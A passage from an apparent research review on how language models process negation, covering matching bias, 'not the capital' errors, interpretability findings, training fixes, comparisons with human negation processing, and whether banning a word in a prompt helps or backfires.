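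A more informative test would give models both the implicit cards and cards rewritten with explicit negation, which weakens matching in people. If the index stayed the same, that would be evidence against Evans's explanation for models. A fall would be less decisive, because with explicit negation every card mentions the named item, so a model that only compared words would lose its preference too. The pack in which 90% of cards have a 3 could then separate the remaining explanations, since a model that kept choosing the 3 there would not be looking for the most informative card.

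To find out whether models copy matching bias from their training text, researchers would have to control that text. They could train two otherwise identical models, leaving discussion of the four-card task and of experiments on human reasoning out of one model's training text. If both models showed the bias equally, and if explicit wording, realistic content and common named items changed their choices as they change people's, the best explanation would be a cause shared by people and models. If only the model trained with those discussions showed the bias, it most likely learned the mistake from descriptions of people making it.

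## Whether models miss the word "not" or register it and are overruled

Language models also make mistakes with "not" when there is no rule to test. Asked "What is not the capital of Spain?", a model may say "Madrid", the same answer it gives without the "not". Recent studies of the inner workings of models mostly support the explanation that the "not" does make "Madrid" less likely inside the model, but something else favours "Madrid" strongly enough to outweigh this effect. The alternative explanation is that models don't understand negation.

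The question mentions Spain but not Madrid, so this error isn't matching bias in the original sense. It is still relevant to matching, because a model that turns the same cards with or without "not" in the rule might have missed the word or registered it too weakly.

### The early benchmarks and what has changed

The view that models don't understand negation goes back to *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models* (Kassner and Schütze, 2019), which found that the early model BERT completed both "Birds can" and "Birds cannot" with "fly". *Language models are not naysayers* (Truong, Baldwin and colleagues, 2023) found that larger models were even less sensitive to negation than smaller ones, and that only models trained to follow instructions beat chance on inferences involving negation. *This is not a Dataset* (García-Ferrero, Altuna and colleagues, 2023) tested models on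 about 400,000 sentences and found that they relied on superficial cues. Further training reduced this problem but did not solve it.

The best models now make no mistakes on some difficult tests of negation. In *Not What You Meant*, Bao, Mensfelt and colleagues (2026) gave models sets of rules whose consequences depend on how one reads "not". For example, suppose e is true if f is not true, and f is true if e is not true. Then either could be true without the other. On one reading, e counts as true because it is true in at least one consistent case. On a stricter reading, e would have to be true in every consistent case, so it does not count as true. On a third, its truth is undefined. When the prompt specified the reading, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol gave the right answer every time. Three open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters scored between 31% and 74%, depending on the model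 and the reading.

It is therefore no longer plausible that the best models can't process negation at all, but Claude Sonnet 5 still often makes the Madrid mistake.

### Repeating the answer under "not"

Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, built 105,048 pairs of prompts that differ only in a negation. They took the affirmative prompts from six existing benchmarks (two on facts, two on reasoning from supplied information and two on pictures) and negated them by adding "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means". About half of the pairs were for testing.

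They gave each model the two versions separately. If a model answered the affirmed version correctly, they checked whether it repeated that answer for the negated one. If the answer changed, they checked whether the new one was still the right kind of thing, such as a city. GPT-5.6 Luna, one of the eight models tested, made these judgments. On a sample, it agreed with the majority of human annotators about repetition in 98% of cases.

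| Model | Correct without "not", % | Repeated under "not", % | Changed answers of the right kind, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 33 | 61 | 94 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 42 | 53 | 97 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 45 | 37 | 98 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 47 | 47 | 97 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39 | 71 | 87 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 32 | 54 | 93 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52 | 52 | 96 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54 | 40 | 95 |

The figures for Llama and OLMo leave out the picture questions, which those models can't process. Larger Gemma models repeated themselves less, the opposite of the trend Truong and colleagues found in 2023. When a model changed its answer, it nearly always gave another answer of the right kind.

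On average across the six open models, a model was more likely to wrongly repeat its original answer after "not" was added to the question if it had been confident in that answer, although the strength of this link varied between models. Models also tended to give a particular reply to negated questions of a given type, and they repeated the original answer more often when it matched that reply. This was true in 42 of the 44 combinations of model and benchmark that Yoon and colleagues could compare.

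### How a "not" changes the answer

A language model processes a prompt in a series of layers. In each layer, components called attention heads bring information from earlier words to later ones, and neurons then transform the information held at each word. The model predicts the start of its answer from the information at the end of the prompt. Yoon and colleagues traced the effect of a "not" through this process. They worked mainly with Gemma 3 12B and used cases where the "not" had changed the answer.

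The effect of "not" first reaches the words that specify the kind of answer, such as "the capital of", most strongly around layers 8 to 11. From these and other words, it reaches the end of the prompt around layers 22 to 25. To find this route, the researchers replaced the information on one path at a time with that from the affirmed prompt, and measured how far the model's preference moved back towards its original answer. Replacing what came directly from "not" to the end of the prompt moved the preference 1.3% of the way back, compared with 21.9% for what came from words like "the capital of".

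The "not" shifts the model's internal state at the end of the prompt in much the same direction whatever the question is about. The shifts for individual questions had an average similarity of .85 to the mean shift, where 1 means an identical direction. This common shift acts like a general signal to answer differently, without specifying Paris or any other answer, and later layers turn it into a particular alternative.

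To test whether the signal causes the change, Yoon and colleagues subtracted it while the model processed the negated question. This restored the original answer in up to 48.6% of cases, compared with fewer than 5% when they reran the model without the subtraction. The intervention also worked in Gemma 3 4B, but it was much weaker in Qwen3.5, where the original answer returned in 12% of cases, compared with 1% without it. In Llama 3.1 it made no difference at the layer used for this comparison, although subtracting the signal at an earlier layer had some effect. The idea of a single signal therefore fits the Gemma models better than the other two.

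After the signal arrives, attention heads that had retrieved "Madrid" take less information from "Spain", while other heads take more from "the capital of", which keeps the answer a city. Certain neurons then push the answer towards a particular city, such as Paris. When the researchers reset five of the heads and 256 of the neurons to their values from the affirmed prompt, the model's preference moved 35% of the way back towards the original answer. Resetting the same number of randomly chosen heads and neurons moved it about 2% of the way.

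The neurons tend to promote the same few candidates even when the original answers differ. This would explain why models often give the same replies, and why they do worse when their usual reply is the one they should avoid. When asked for any city except Madrid, the model lowers the probability of Madrid and raises that of a city it often gives in such cases, rather than searching through all the other cities. The two adjustments can conflict.

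"Promoting an alternative" slightly overstates what the neurons do. When Yoon and colleagues doubled the change that the "not" had caused in these neurons, the probability of the original answer fell sharply and the probability of the alternative fell a little. The alternative gained relative to the original answer mainly because the original answer's probability fell more.

The same changes occur when the model repeats itself, but they are weaker. Under "not", the share of attention that one retrieval head in Gemma 3 12B gave to words such as "Spain" fell from 36% to 9% when the model changed its answer, and from 38% to 17% when it repeated itself. In a separate set of repeated answers, strengthening the changes in selected heads and neurons reduced the share of repeats from 100% to 58%, while doing the same to random components hardly reduced it.

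This is good evidence that the model registers the "not" even when it gives the wrong answer. But more than half of the errors remained after the intervention, so these components can't fully explain them. The link with confidence is also unexplained. If confident answers persist because the heads retrieve them more strongly, those heads should have supported the original answer more in the failures than in the successes. Yoon and colleagues looked for this difference in four models and found it in none.

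### Training a stronger response to "not"

If the response to "not" is present but too weak, training might only need to amplify it. Yoon and colleagues developed a method that does this, Adaptive Logit Inversion Training, or ALiT. It uses the scores, called logits, that a model gives to each possible first word or word fragment of its answer. For every candidate, the training target is

target score = affirmed score + β × (negated score − affirmed score).

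With β = 1, the target is the model's existing response to the negated question. A larger β exaggerates the effect of the "not". For each question, the method uses the smallest β, up to a limit of 20, at which another candidate leads the original answer by at least as much as the original answer led on the affirmed question.

Suppose "Madrid" scores 10 and "Paris", the runner-up, scores 6 on the affirmed question, and the "not" changes these scores to 8 and 7. Madrid is still ahead, so the model repeats it. Madrid's original lead was 4, so Paris now has to lead by 4. That requires (6 + β) − (10 − 2β) = 4, or β ≈ 2.7, which gives target scores of about 8.7 for Paris and 4.7 for Madrid. If the original answer had been more confident, its lead would have been bigger and β would need to be larger.

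The researchers trained Gemma 3 12B in this way on questions from PopQA, one of the two factual benchmarks. On new PopQA questions, the share of answers that changed under "not" rose from 58% to 97%. The table compares this method with three standard training methods on the other five benchmarks. Supervised fine-tuning taught the model to give a specific replacement, taken from its answer to another question of the same type. Unlikelihood training penalised the original answer, and direct preference optimisation taught the model to prefer the replacement to the original. Variety is the share of answers other than the model's most common one for that type of question.

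| Training | Answer changed, % | Right kind, % | Variety, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47 | 97 | 80 |
| ALiT | 85 | 98 | 76 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 87 | 99 | 39 |
| Unlikelihood training | 89 | 58 | 84 |
| Direct preference optimisation | 99 | 53 | 84 |

ALiT was the only method that changed most answers while keeping them both suitable and varied. It barely affected accuracy on the affirmed questions, and the model's average score on four general tests fell only from 78.0% to 77.7%. After supervised fine-tuning, the model had mostly learned a stock reply, giving the same answer to 92% of new PopQA questions.

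ALiT's success suggests that the model's own response to "not" contained most of what it needed. This does not prove the diagnosis, because supervised fine-tuning changed just as many answers without amplifying anything. ALiT also did much less for the hardest cases, where the original answer was the model's most common reply to negated questions. In those cases, the share of changed answers rose only from 34% to 40%.

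### Whether the question is too odd to take literally

Some of the repeated answers might not be mistakes about negation. Hardly anyone who wants information would ask what is not the capital of Spain, because almost any answer would be correct. A cooperative reader might take the "not" for a slip and answer the question the writer probably meant to ask.

The benchmark doesn't rule this out. GPT-5.6 Luna removed questions that were ungrammatical or ambiguous, but it was told to ignore "naturalness or pragmatic plausibility", so questions such as "What is never the capital of India?" remained. Kassner and Schütze had already noted that people rarely write sentences like "The capital of X is not Paris". For that reason, they considered it appropriate when BERT completed "The capital of X is not" with words such as "listed" or "known" instead of a city.

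Models can be sensitive to what a negative question conventionally means. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, asked 29 models whether conclusions followed from statements about what was probable or possible. Some questions began "Is it incorrect that" or "Is it invalid to conclude that", and others "Is it not correct that" or "Is it not valid to conclude that". The two wordings literally mean the same thing, but models answered 52.3% of the first kind correctly and only 33.6% of the second. Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy fell from 79% to 18%, mainly because it said "yes" to 85% of the "not" questions.

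In everyday English, "Is it not correct that" usually invites agreement, so a "yes" may be a normal response to the question and not a failure to notice the "not". Hasan and colleagues point out this ambiguity. The ambiguity can't explain all the errors, since the result for the unambiguous wording, 52.3%, is also poor, but an ordinary reading of a question can still be marked wrong under a literal answer key.

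Some of the results on repeated answers are harder to explain as a charitable reading. A reader who ignored the "not" as a slip would say "Madrid" whether or not it was also a favourite reply to negated questions, but the models repeated an answer more often when it was a favourite. All eight models also repeated answers more often on the benchmark of unfinished statements, such as "The occupation of Enrico Chiesa is not", than on the PopQA questions. A "not" is more natural in such a statement than in a question, so a reader would have less reason to treat it as a slip, although the two benchmarks also differ in other ways.

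The questions are odd, which probably inflates the repeat rates by an unknown amount. Telling the models that the "not" was intentional would be a simple way to find out how much. This objection applies less to the experiments on the models' internals, because they show what the "not" does even if the final answer reflects a charitable reading of the question.

### A correct response overruled in later layers

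An unfinished sentence such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" avoids most of this problem because it has an obvious purpose and many sensible endings. In *How Language Models Process Negation* (ICML 2026), Zhou, Zhou and colleagues tested six models of about 7 billion parameters on 648 pairs of such prompts, made from 162 questions in four wordings. All six were base models, which are trained to continue text but not to follow instructions.

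For each prompt, the researchers compared the model's score for one correct answer with its score for one incorrect answer. For "not an amphibian", for instance, "dog" should score higher than "frog". Random guessing would be right half the time.

| Model | Affirmed, % correct | Negated, % correct | Shifted the right way, % | Negated with late attention disabled, % correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
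| Llama 3.1 | 95.2 | 50.5 | 97.4 | 67.8 |
| Qwen2.5 | 93.5 | 57.6 | 96.0 | 65.4 |
| Qwen3 | 91.8 | 55.7 | 95.2 | 64.2 |
| Gemma 2 | 96.5 | 49.7 | 97.5 | 66.1 |
| Mistral | 96.3 | 45.2 | 95.1 | 65.9 |
| OLMo 2 | 96.3 | 54.0 | 97.8 | 68.7 |

The third column shows that the "not" moved the scores in the right direction in over 95% of pairs, although the second column alone would suggest that the models ignore it or guess. For example, if "frog" led "dog" by 5 points on the affirmed prompt and by 1 point on the negated one, the model would have responded to the "not" and still given the wrong answer.

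This measure is generous because it counts a tiny shift as much as a large one. Part of the shift may also come from the affirmed prompts, which used wordings such as "An animal that is indeed an amphibian". The "indeed" could raise the score of "frog", making the score lower on the negated prompt by comparison even if the "not" did nothing. Changing the model itself gives better evidence.

Zhou and colleagues disabled the attention heads from a chosen layer onwards, so that the last word of the prompt could draw only on itself and a meaningless marker at the start. On average, between 64% and 80% of the attention already goes to these two places, so the intervention is fairly mild. Disabling the heads raised Llama 3.1's accuracy on negated prompts from 50.5% to 67.8%, and the other five models improved by 8 to 21 points. If the models had missed the "not", removing some of their later processing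 shouldn't have helped. They conclude that the late heads promote a shortcut, an answer associated with the topic (such as "frog" for amphibians) whatever else the sentence says.

The gains are somewhat inflated, because the researchers report only the layer that worked best for each model on these same prompts. Around a third of the answers were still wrong, so late attention explains only part of the problem. In Llama 3.1, the effect depended heavily on the layer, as disabling attention around layer 14 made the model worse at negation, while disabling it around layer 17 made it better.

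OLMo 2's training history also suggests that scores near 50% don't just reflect guessing. Across copies of the model saved at many points during training, accuracy on negated prompts dropped steeply early on, then recovered and levelled off. A model that was only guessing would have stayed close to 50%. One would expect the early drop if the model first learned to associate frogs with amphibians and only later learned enough about "not" to partly offset that association.

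Both groups of researchers think that models register the "not" before something overrules it, but they disagree about what does. Zhou and colleagues think a separate mechanism in later layers competes with the correct response. Yoon and colleagues think the response itself is sometimes too weak, or leans towards the answer it should exclude. Both could be true of the same model, since a response that is strong enough on its own may be too weak when another mechanism competes with it.

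### Suppression and construction

Zhou and colleagues also asked how models reach the right answer when they do. One possibility is suppression, where the model makes animals in general more likely as answers and then makes amphibians less likely. The other is construction, where it builds a representation of "not an amphibian" and uses that to find suitable answers. For "not a gas", suppression would only make gases less likely, while construction would make solids and liquids more likely.

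The researchers found evidence of both in Llama 3.1 and Mistral. By layer 4 of Llama 3.1, they could tell almost perfectly from the model's internal state at the word "amphibian" whether a "not" came before it. In the middle layers, attention heads carry information about the negated phrase to the end of the prompt. The researchers translated the output of these heads into the words it made more or less likely. When the prompt contained "not in Asia", the output made "America" more likely, and when it contained "not located near the ocean", the output made "inland" more likely.

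Zhou and colleagues then used an AI model, gpt-oss-120b, to check the ten most favoured words in each of several middle layers. In over 80% of the examples, it found at least one word related to the negated phrase, which points to construction. In over 30%, it found words related to the original concept among those the heads made least likely, which points to suppression. The researchers conclude that construction is the main process.

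The counts don't support a conclusion that strong. Many more things are "not in Asia" than in Asia, so it is easier to find a word connected with the negated phrase by chance. The annotator also had dozens of words to choose from in each example, and the sample answer in its instructions accepted "Remaining" as evidence for "not biodegradable". Running the same search on words from unrelated prompts would show how often it finds false connections. The examples suggest that construction happens, but not that it matters more than suppression.

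The Gemma model that Yoon and colleagues studied seems to do less to construct an alternative. It keeps the right kind of answer and tends towards one in particular, without working out which alternatives the original answer leaves open. The prompts may explain some of the difference. "Not a gas" leaves only a few named possibilities, whereas "not the capital of Spain" leaves every other city in the world.

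### How people represent a negated phrase

Psychologists have had a similar debate about people. *Mental simulation of the factual and the illusory in negation processing* describes the two main theories. According to the two-step theory, someone who reads that a coconut is not broken first imagines a broken coconut and then a whole one. According to the fusion theory, they can imagine the whole coconut straight away.

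The number of alternatives may matter here too. *Can We Prepare to Negate?* explains that supporters of the fusion theory expect people to go straight from "not open" to "closed", since a door has only two states. "The dress was not red" doesn't say what colour the dress was, so people start by representing a red one. The first case resembles construction. In the second, people have to keep the negated idea in mind because they have nothing definite to replace it with.

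Zuanazzi, Ripollés and colleagues (2024), in *Negation mitigates rather than inverts the neural representations of adjectives*, tracked how such an interpretation develops. In an online experiment, 78 people read phrases such as "really good" and "not good" one word at a time and moved a mouse to rate their meaning on a scale, for example from bad to good. After reading "not good", people first moved the cursor towards "good" between 450 and 580 milliseconds after the adjective appeared. From 700 milliseconds, they moved it towards "bad", but stopped short of where they placed "bad" itself. A second group of 55 people, who received no feedback on their ratings, did the same.

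In a further experiment, the researchers used recordings of brain activity to identify which adjective people had read. They could still do so when the adjective followed "not", but less accurately. They concluded that "not" weakens the meaning of an adjective instead of reversing it. Coopmans, Mai and Martin (2024), in *"Not" in the brain and behavior*, point out that the brain's response to "good" might be similar with and without "not" partly because people see the same word. They add that the method suits adjectives with a clear opposite, and that it is unclear what to compare with "not touch".

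The human evidence doesn't support the sharp contrast Yoon and colleagues draw between models and people. They say people retrieve the original meaning and use it to decide what to exclude, while models merely suppress it. But the weakening that Zuanazzi and colleagues found in people looks a lot like suppression, and supporters of the fusion theory deny that people always need the original meaning first. The tasks also differ, because the people in these studies only had to understand a phrase, whereas the models had to come up with an alternative.

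Unusual questions may be hard for people too. *"Looking at" Negation* cites studies in which people understood negative sentences as quickly as affirmative ones, or faster, when the context made the negation appropriate. Other studies found that people were slower with negation even in a supportive context. *Inhibitory Mechanisms in the Processing of Negations* suggests that this may be partly because laboratory tasks are artificial and partly because negation takes more mental effort. It would therefore be useful to know how often people, answering quickly, say "Madrid" when asked what is not the capital of Spain.

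### Why repeating an answer isn't matching

A model that picked what the question names would answer "Spain". "Madrid" comes from the model's knowledge of Spain, just as "frog" comes from what it has learned about amphibians. In the benchmarks that supply documents, the original answer may appear in the text, but the question doesn't name it. These errors show how strongly an associated answer can compete with a "not", which is separate from the effect of a forbidden word spelled out in the prompt.

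Missing the "not" would not be enough to produce matching in the four-card task. A model that ignored every "not" but otherwise reasoned correctly would turn the A and the 4 under all four rules, and none of the models Abe and colleagues tested did this. Models that match also turn the 3 under "if A then 3", which contains no "not" to miss. An explanation of matching therefore also has to cover why models choose the number named in the rule.

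## Whether naming an option draws a model towards it

Naming an answer in a question often draws smaller language models towards it, even when that answer is wrong. But forbidding a word by name usually makes it less likely to appear. A model told "don't mention the price" is in much the same position as a person testing the rule "if A then not 3". The price is the topic of the instruction, and only the negation shows that the writer wants it left out.

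### Why obedience can mislead

A model that produced whatever an instruction named, largely ignoring the rest of the sentence, would usually appear to follow instructions, because most of them name something the writer wants. *Prompts in the Wild* (2026), an analysis of prompts in developers' code, classed only 7% of instructions as negative, so the model would score well on a test with the same mix. It would fail when an instruction named something the writer did not want, which is common enough to matter, since about 31% of the prompts contained at least one negative instruction. Good performance on ordinary instructions is therefore weak evidence that a model will follow a prohibition.

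Counting how often models break bans isn't enough to test whether they follow instructions only shallowly, because developers tend to forbid what models already do too often, such as writing at length or inventing facts. A model that uses bullet points after reading "no bullet points" may be responding to the words "bullet points", or it may have a habit of using them. To tell which, researchers need to know how likely the model is to use bullet points when the prompt doesn't mention them.

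### Naming an answer in a question

*Framing QA* (Kim, Bean and colleagues, 2026) tested nine open models on cases from law, finance and medicine. In one case, a person wanted to sue a national chain whose local shop had closed, and asked which office to name in the claim. The right category was "courts", and one of the wrong ones was "consumer". The multiple-choice part used a neutral question about which of four options applied, and other versions that named one of the options, such as "Is this a consumer question?"

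The nine models answered 55% to 62% of the neutral questions correctly. They scored 70% to 90% on versions that favoured the right option and 48% to 62% on versions that favoured a wrong one. Two of the models scored slightly higher on the versions that favoured a wrong option than on the neutral questions.

These averages understate the harm from naming a wrong option. They include questions that gave a reason for a wrong option without naming it. Accuracy on those was 67% to 85%, higher than on neutral questions, probably because their template names the right option, although Kim and colleagues describe the question as neutral. The table leaves these questions out and shows accuracy on questions that named an option and gave no reasons.

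| Model | Right option named, % | Wrong option named, % | Gap, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 88 | 28 | 60 |
| Mistral 24B | 74 | 55 | 19 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 90 | 29 | 60 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 85 | 41 | 43 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 82 | 48 | 34 |
| Phi-3 3.8B | 80 | 44 | 36 |
| Phi-4 14B | 70 | 55 | 15 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84 | 34 | 50 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 67 | 61 | 6 |

The gap would be 100 points for a model that always chose the named option and 0 for a model unaffected by the naming. Within each family, the larger models have a much smaller gap.

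When a question already named the wrong option, adding a reason for choosing it did not further harm performance. Eight of the nine models did slightly better with the reason. The models therefore seem to have responded to the suggestion itself, and the quality of the argument mattered little.

None of the multiple-choice questions contains a "not", so this isn't yet matching bias. Someone who asks "Is this a consumer question?" may well suspect that it is, and a model might reasonably give that suspicion some weight. Asking "This isn't a consumer question, is it?" would help show whether a model is deferring to the person asking or is drawn to the named option. Deference would make it less likely to choose "consumer", while a pull towards the named option would make it more likely to.

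Kim and colleagues did use negation in a separate part of their study, which asked yes/no questions such as "This is not a courts question, correct?" No model answered every version of any case correctly. That standard is very strict. Cases averaged about 63 versions each, and a model that was right 95% of the time, with random errors, would get all 63 right in only 4% of cases. The average accuracy of 52% to 61% is more informative, because a model that always answered "yes" would score 50%.

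Even this average is hard to interpret, because "no" can either reject the negated statement or agree with it. If the case is about the courts, the answer key has "no", meaning "no, that's not correct", but a person might say "yes", meaning "yes, it is". If the case is about something else, the key has "yes", but "no, it isn't" is also a natural reply. A model that understood every question but used "yes" and "no" in this second way would get all the plain questions right and all the negated ones wrong, so it would score 50% and never complete a case.

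The models answered the plain questions more consistently than the negated ones. On the negated ones, they might have missed the "not" or answered in the other sense, and we can't tell which from one-word replies. The models also had to answer at once. A model that reasons first might be less affected by the named option, since the reasoning models that Abe and colleagues tested showed almost no matching on abstract rules.

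### Telling a model not to use a word

When a prompt bans a word, it names an answer that the writer clearly doesn't want, so deference to the writer can't explain why a model uses it. In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) gave the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5 2,500 prompts that each had one obvious missing word, such as "The capital of France is". The model had to answer in one word, either freely or with an added instruction not to use the expected word. Rana later corrected several errors and reran all the experiments, and the figures here are the corrected ones.

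For each prompt, Rana first measured the probability that the model would give the word when it wasn't banned, then sampled 16 answers with the ban in place.

| Probability of the word without the ban | Prompts | Answers that broke the ban, % |
|---|---|---|
| Under 20% | 1,004 | 5 |
| 20% to 40% | 165 | 14 |
| 40% to 60% | 146 | 21 |
| 60% to 80% | 282 | 22 |
| 80% or more | 903 | 44 |

Every ban named the word, so naming alone can't explain why the share of broken bans rose from 5% to 44%. The model failed mostly when the banned word was an answer it would otherwise have given with high probability. That probability is still a poor predictor for any single prompt, because prompts with similar probabilities had very different results.

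Rana then looked at the model's most likely answer to each prompt under the ban. It was the forbidden word in 624 cases, which count as failures. In 27% of these, the ban had raised the word's probability, which is called priming. In 40%, the ban had lowered the probability by more than 10 percentage points, but the word was still the most likely answer. In the remaining 33%, the ban had made little difference. The ban also raised the word's probability in 13% of the successes, so priming is about twice as common in failures but explains only a minority of them.

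Rana gives particular weight to failures where the word was unlikely to begin with. In the 62 failures where its original probability was under 20%, the ban raised that probability by 41 points on average. A rise is expected in these cases, because an unlikely word can hardly become the model's most likely answer without becoming more probable. A fairer measure averages the failures with the successes. In the 942 successes in that group, the probability fell by about 2 points, so the rises and falls almost cancel out and the ban did nothing useful on average. For words with an original probability of 80% or more, the same calculation gives an average fall of 56 points, so the ban helped a great deal.

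The experiment can't isolate the effect of naming a word, because every ban named the word it prohibited. Rana suggests alternatives such as "Do not mention any cities" but didn't test them.

Banning words by name also seems to do more good than harm in the game Taboo, where players describe a word without using a list of related words. In *Don't Say It!*, Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026) gave models 194 Italian cards. Only 34% of Gemma 3 4B's descriptions followed the rules when the prompt did not mention the forbidden words, compared with 91% when the prompt listed and banned them. With the ban, gpt-oss-20b followed the rules in 97% of its descriptions when it used reasoning and 72% when it did not. Suppressing the forbidden concepts inside Gemma, without listing the words in the prompt, worked for only 56% of descriptions.

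The idea that bans backfire comes partly from psychology, where people who try not to think of a white bear may end up thinking of it more. *Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback* (2024) describes a similar problem in language models, where mentioning a topic makes a model more likely to raise it, even when told to avoid it. In *Don't Think of the White Bear*, Mann, Saxena and Tandon (2025) report a rebound that appeared immediately after such an instruction and grew stronger when a longer or related text followed.

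*The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) found a weaker effect. A forbidden concept was easier to detect inside the model than one the prompt never mentioned, but harder than one the prompt mentioned without forbidding it. That would fit both sets of behaviour. Naming the concept leaves a trace, the "not" weakens it, and the balance between the two depends on how likely the word was and on what comes between the ban and the answer.

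A model's habits can also make one ban much harder to obey than another. *Inverse IFEval* (2025) tested instructions that go against what models learn in training. On the English questions, a 235-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 scored 85% when told to write code without comments but 22% when told to avoid usual formatting such as bullet points. A version of the same size that reasons before answering scored 80% and 58% on the same two tasks. The tasks differ in other ways, but both name what the model must leave out, so naming doesn't explain why one was so much harder.

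### Whether positive wording works better

Developers often advise people to tell a model what to do instead of what not to do. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, which covers models up to Claude Fable 5.2, recommends replacing "Do not use markdown in your response" with a request for flowing prose. It also says that removing markdown from the prompt can reduce the amount of markdown in the answer. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* likewise has a sample prompt that asks for clear, concise paragraphs.

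Both companies still use some bans. Anthropic's longer sample prompt includes "DO NOT use ordered lists", and OpenAI's has a list of words to avoid, including "delve" and "leverage". Anthropic also recommends explaining a ban, for instance by saying that software will read the answer aloud and can't pronounce an ellipsis. An example on an OpenAI help page keeps a ban on asking customers for personal data and adds that the model should refer them to a help article instead. *A Tutorial on Prompt Engineering* (2026) recommends positive wording for standards of quality and negative wording for firm limits, such as not deleting data without confirmation. This is sensible because it is easier to forbid one dangerous action than to list all the safe ones.

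Replacing "no markdown" with "flowing prose" removes the negation and also names the wanted thing instead of the unwanted one. In *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) mainly tested the first change. They gave models 100 short tasks with a required number of words, N, and varied only how they stated the requirement. The table shows results for eleven models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

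| Instruction | Answers of the right length, % |
|---|---|
| Answer using exactly N words | 49.5 |
| Do not fail to answer using exactly N words | 50.1 |
| Avoid giving an answer that is not exactly N words | 46.9 |
| Never use more or fewer than N words | 40.8 |
| Do not use more or fewer than N words | 39.0 |
| Avoid using any number of words other than N | 28.9 |

All six versions name the number the writer wants, so a model that simply followed the named number would do equally well on each. The losses with "do not" and "avoid" therefore aren't matching bias. Five people read the instructions, and for each wording, at least 90% of their judgments were that it required exactly N words.

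The word "not" isn't the main cause either. The second and third versions are negative, yet they did about as well as the first. In a further test, nine models succeeded 54.9% of the time with the original positive wording and 48.2% with a longer positive wording. With "The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N", they succeeded 36.7% of the time, nearly as low as the 33.8% for the last wording in the table.

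All the successful wordings, including the longer positive one, contain the phrase "exactly N words", and none of the less successful ones do. Four other negative wordings in the study also lack the phrase, and they scored between 19% and 37%. This fits the argument about shallow instruction following, which supposes that models respond to a familiar phrase and give less weight to the sentence around it. However, it is only a pattern across a dozen wordings, and Zhan and colleagues did not design the test to examine it.

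Another of their tests produced the opposite of matching. The models had to use a given keyword exactly once. For six models, success fell from 77% with a positive instruction to 55% with "do not" and 44% with "avoid", mainly because they left the keyword out. In a larger group of seven models, the share of answers without the keyword rose from 23% with the positive wording to 59% with "avoid". The negative wording seems to have pushed the models away from a word they needed. Negative wording was not always worse, however. When the instructions were to produce data in the JSON format, "avoid" gave the best results, although only 21% of answers succeeded even then.

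There is less evidence for the other half of the advice, which is to name something to do. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026) examined models playing a person with a particular attitude to risk. The attitude also affected their answers to unrelated questions. An instruction that set out where the attitude applied and what to do elsewhere usually contained this influence, while a prohibition alone seldom did. The fuller instruction gave more information as well as using different wording, so this result supports adding a direction to a ban more than removing the ban.

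### What it costs to obey a small ban

A model can obey a ban and still give a worse answer. In *One Token Away from Collapse*, Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026) added small restrictions, such as using no commas or never using the word "the", to 40 requests for explanations, advice and analysis. Llama 3.1 8B obeyed most of these restrictions at least 92% of the time. But banning commas shortened its average answer from 685 to 297 tokens (words or word fragments).

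AI judges compared each restricted answer with an unrestricted one. Depending on the judge, the restricted answers were rated 14% to 17% less comprehensive for Mistral 7B, 23% to 26% for Llama and 40% to 48% for Qwen2.5 7B. The loss for GPT-4o-mini, a commercial model, was 31%. A shorter answer will usually look less comprehensive, and some readers might prefer it, so these figures don't directly measure a loss of usefulness.

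The models could often write a longer answer without breaking the ban. When the researchers let them answer freely and then rewrite the result without commas or without "the", Llama's final text kept 96% of its normal length, Mistral's 91% and Qwen's 59%. When the ban was in the original request, the answers kept 49%, 52% and 13%. Versions of the three models that had not been trained to follow instructions showed no consistent loss. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues conclude that this training ties good answers to a few familiar formats, and that a model gives a minimal answer when a ban rules those formats out.

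This problem is easy to overlook. A test that checks only for commas would give these answers full marks. When a judge scored Llama's answers separately, the average loss was only 3.5%, compared with 23% when the same judge saw both answers together.

The results for the restriction on lists fit the advice to say what to do instead. That restriction included a direction to write flowing prose, and it caused the smallest loss for GPT-4o-mini, at 15%. Banning commas alone caused a 42% loss, but banning both commas and lists caused a loss of only 27%. A second restriction ought to make the task harder, so the direction to write prose may have helped. But the experiment didn't compare positive and negative versions of the same restriction, so the result is only suggestive.

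In the Taboo experiment, too, descriptions were harder to guess when Gemma avoided the forbidden words by following instructions than when software blocked them as it wrote. Used as the guesser, Gemma placed the target among its ten most likely answers for 11% of the descriptions written under instructions and 17% of those written with blocking. In these cases, the models avoided the words but also left out useful content, whereas matching would have led them to use the words.

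### An experiment to separate the explanations

A model that says a banned word might be drawn to the word because the ban names it, or might be unable to give up its usual answer. An adapted version of the negations paradigm can separate these two explanations. Suppose a model must reply with either "apple" or "quince", and nearly always says "apple" without further instructions. Researchers then give it four instructions.

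| Instruction | Correct answer | If drawn to the named word | If it keeps its usual answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer "apple" | apple | apple | apple |
| Do not answer "apple" | quince | apple | apple |
| Answer "quince" | quince | quince | apple |
| Do not answer "quince" | apple | quince | apple |

The second instruction can't distinguish the two explanations on its own, just as "if A then 3" can't distinguish matching from confirmation bias. The fourth instruction can distinguish them, because only a model drawn to the named word would say "quince". A model drawn to the named word would score 1 on a matching index calculated as it is for the cards, while a correct model and one that kept its usual answer would both score 0.

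Rana's study contains only bans, and Kim and colleagues' multiple-choice questions contain no negation, so neither study covers all four instructions. Qwen2.5 rarely broke bans on unlikely words, which suggests that it would usually pass the fourth test and fail mainly on the second.

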